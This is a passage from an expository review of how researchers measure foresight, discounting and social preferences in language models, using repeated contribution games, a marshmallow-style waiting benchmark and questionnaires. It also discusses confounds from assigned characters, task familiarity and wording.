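More recently, *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) tested Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B, three models that anyone can download. Each model played games of one to five rounds with a simple computer program as its partner. In every round, the model chose a number from 0 to 10, such as how many tokens to contribute to a shared fund. The prompt explained the game's rules and how the partner would behave.

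In these games, the strategies lead to different choices only if a choice affects later rounds. Suppose each token a player contributes returns 0.6 tokens to the player and gives the partner 0.8, and the partner always copies the player's previous contribution. A player who contributes one token then loses 0.4 tokens now and gains 0.8 in the next round. A selfish planner with a discount factor above 0.5 should contribute in every round except the last, while a selfish next-step player should never contribute. If the partner instead contributes a fixed amount, neither type of player has a reason to contribute.

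A generous player might contribute without looking ahead at all. The last round helps to distinguish such a player from a selfish planner, because only the generous player keeps contributing then. For the same reason, one-round games provide information about preferences that does not depend on foresight.

The Preference-Behavior Model of Abels and colleagues estimates how much weight a language model gives to its own payoff, its partner's payoff, inequality and an environmental outcome. At the same time, it estimates the language model's discount factor, its probability of considering only the present round, its amount of noise, its tendency to repeat choices, and its rate of completely random choices.

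A low discount factor can be hard to tell from occasional one-step planning, but repeating a situation helps. In the example, a selfish player with a discount factor of 0.3 never contributes, while a patient one that plans ahead on 70 per cent of its decisions, and considers only the present round on the rest, contributes 70 per cent of the time. The experimenters ran 100 situations per game ten times each, which should help distinguish the two if the choices are not too noisy.

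The estimates will stay close to the starting assumptions when the choices contain little information about foresight. These assumptions favour far-sighted play, with an average discount factor of 0.8 and an average probability of 0.2 for one-step planning. An estimate near these values would therefore be weak evidence of foresight.

To check the estimated preferences, Abels and colleagues gave the models instructions describing 24 characters, such as someone who cares only about the environment. For the 23 characters with definite priorities, intended and estimated preferences correlated at 0.87 to 0.92, depending on the game. This is encouraging, but the characters did not differ in patience, so the comparison does not test the estimates of discounting or planning. A recovery check on simulated players with known discount factors would have tested those estimates, but the researchers did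 not report one.

The full model also predicted new choices better than a simpler model that assumed perfect planning and almost no noise. But the simpler model left out discounting, one-step planning, repetition and random choices all at once. Any of these could explain the improvement, so the better predictions are not evidence that the language models were short-sighted. Abels and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not guarantee a unique separation of preferences from decision-making.

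### Waiting for a second marshmallow

In a famous series of experiments at Stanford University, children could eat one marshmallow immediately or wait for two. Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung (2026) turned this into a game for language models in *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs*. In each of about 20 simulated minutes, an agent chooses to wait or to eat the marshmallow. Eating earns 1 point and ends the game for that agent, and waiting until the end earns 2. A next-step player eats at once, and a planner waits if its discount factor is above about 0.97 per minute. An agent can eat only once, so it can't learn the payoffs by trial and error and has to rely on the prompt and what it already knows about the experiment.

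All the agents ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. In 19,200 runs, 12.5 per cent ate at the first opportunity, 24 per cent ate at some point, and the rest waited to the end. Discounting does not easily explain why some agents waited before eating. If two marshmallows in 20 minutes are worth more to an agent than one now, two in ten minutes are worth even more, whether the agent discounts hyperbolically or by a constant factor. Almost half the agents that ate had waited first, so something else must have changed their answers. It may have been random variation, or the influence of other agents, since those that could see what others did were more likely to eat.

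The overall rate of waiting is a poor measure of the model's patience because it depends on the characters that the experimenters assigned. They described some agents as children, adults or older people, and some as craving sweets. In any minute, the odds of eating were 66 times as high for a child as for an adult. If an adult has a 0.1 per cent chance of eating in each minute, the chance of eating within 20 minutes is about 2 per cent for the adult and about 72 per cent for a child. When the experimenters left out both age and liking for sweets, nearly all agents waited.

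The model may have given the answers expected of a hungry child or a sensible adult, which is a simpler explanation than saying that one model has dozens of different discount factors. Manakina and colleagues also found that agents that had to question themselves before answering were more likely to eat than agents that could choose whether to question themselves, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Adding such a step to encourage careful planning might therefore change agents' choices for reasons other than better planning.

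Artificial agents can be given the delay-discounting questionnaires used with people, which involve no gambling game. The answers can separate impatient from patient choosers, but they cannot detect a failure to plan, because each question states the later amount. Cook and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which a language model divided budgets between options, including payments at different times, and chose at least as consistently as people do. But a model can answer consistently by imitating what people have written about such choices, even though it receives no money and does not wait.

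Such answers also may not predict what a model does in a game. Abels and colleagues gave their three models 15 standard and new tests of social and environmental preferences. Without instructions about what to value, the models treated their own and another person's payoff about equally in these tests, but strongly favoured their own payoff in the games. The difference persisted in the last round, when there was no future to plan for. The tests did not measure patience, but the result is a reason to be cautious about questionnaires that do.

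### Familiar tasks, instructions and wording

Experimenters can usually find people who have never heard of a task, but language models have been trained on much of the research literature. Cook and colleagues found that many models immediately recognised the job-search problem as a well-known one in economics. A model that recognises a task may repeat the textbook answer without working out the consequences of its choices, so the researchers also described the problem as a decision about when to sell something on a market.

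Changing a task's rules guards against memorized answers better than changing its cover story. In the Harvard game, for example, the experimenter can raise the tempting option's immediate advantage until even a patient player should choose it. A model that has only learned that the other option is the right answer will keep choosing that option, while one that plans ahead will switch.

Instructions can supply the goal that the experimenter is trying to measure. If the prompt asks for the highest total, the choices show how well the model can pursue that goal. If the prompt doesn't mention a goal, the model has to infer what the user wants. An experimenter could ask the same model to maximise the next reward in some runs and the total in others, and give no goal in the rest. A model that can do both on request but takes the immediate reward when given no goal can plan but doesn't do so by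 default. If a model fails when asked for the total, it probably can't plan well enough in that task or doesn't understand it.

The wording of a task can affect a model's choices even when the payoffs stay the same. In a game where one player decides how to divide a sum of money, most of the models that Cook and colleagues tested gave away about half. When the same decision appeared as a currency trade, two Llama 4 models gave away nothing. Models also differ in what changes their answers. Assigned characters explained about two thirds of the variation in Gemma 3's answers, but less than 6 per cent for each of the other models in that comparison. A result from one prompt and one model is therefore a poor guide to other prompts, and especially to other models.

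Language models have a great advantage over people as subjects because an experimenter can start many runs from exactly the same text, with no memory of earlier games. The experimenter can give hundreds of copies the same history of choices and rewards, change only the number of trials that remain, and compare the next choice. Abels and colleagues varied the number of rounds, but also many other features of the games at the same time. A direct comparison would be cheap to run on the strongest current models, and it could use several wordings and unfamiliar payoff schedules.
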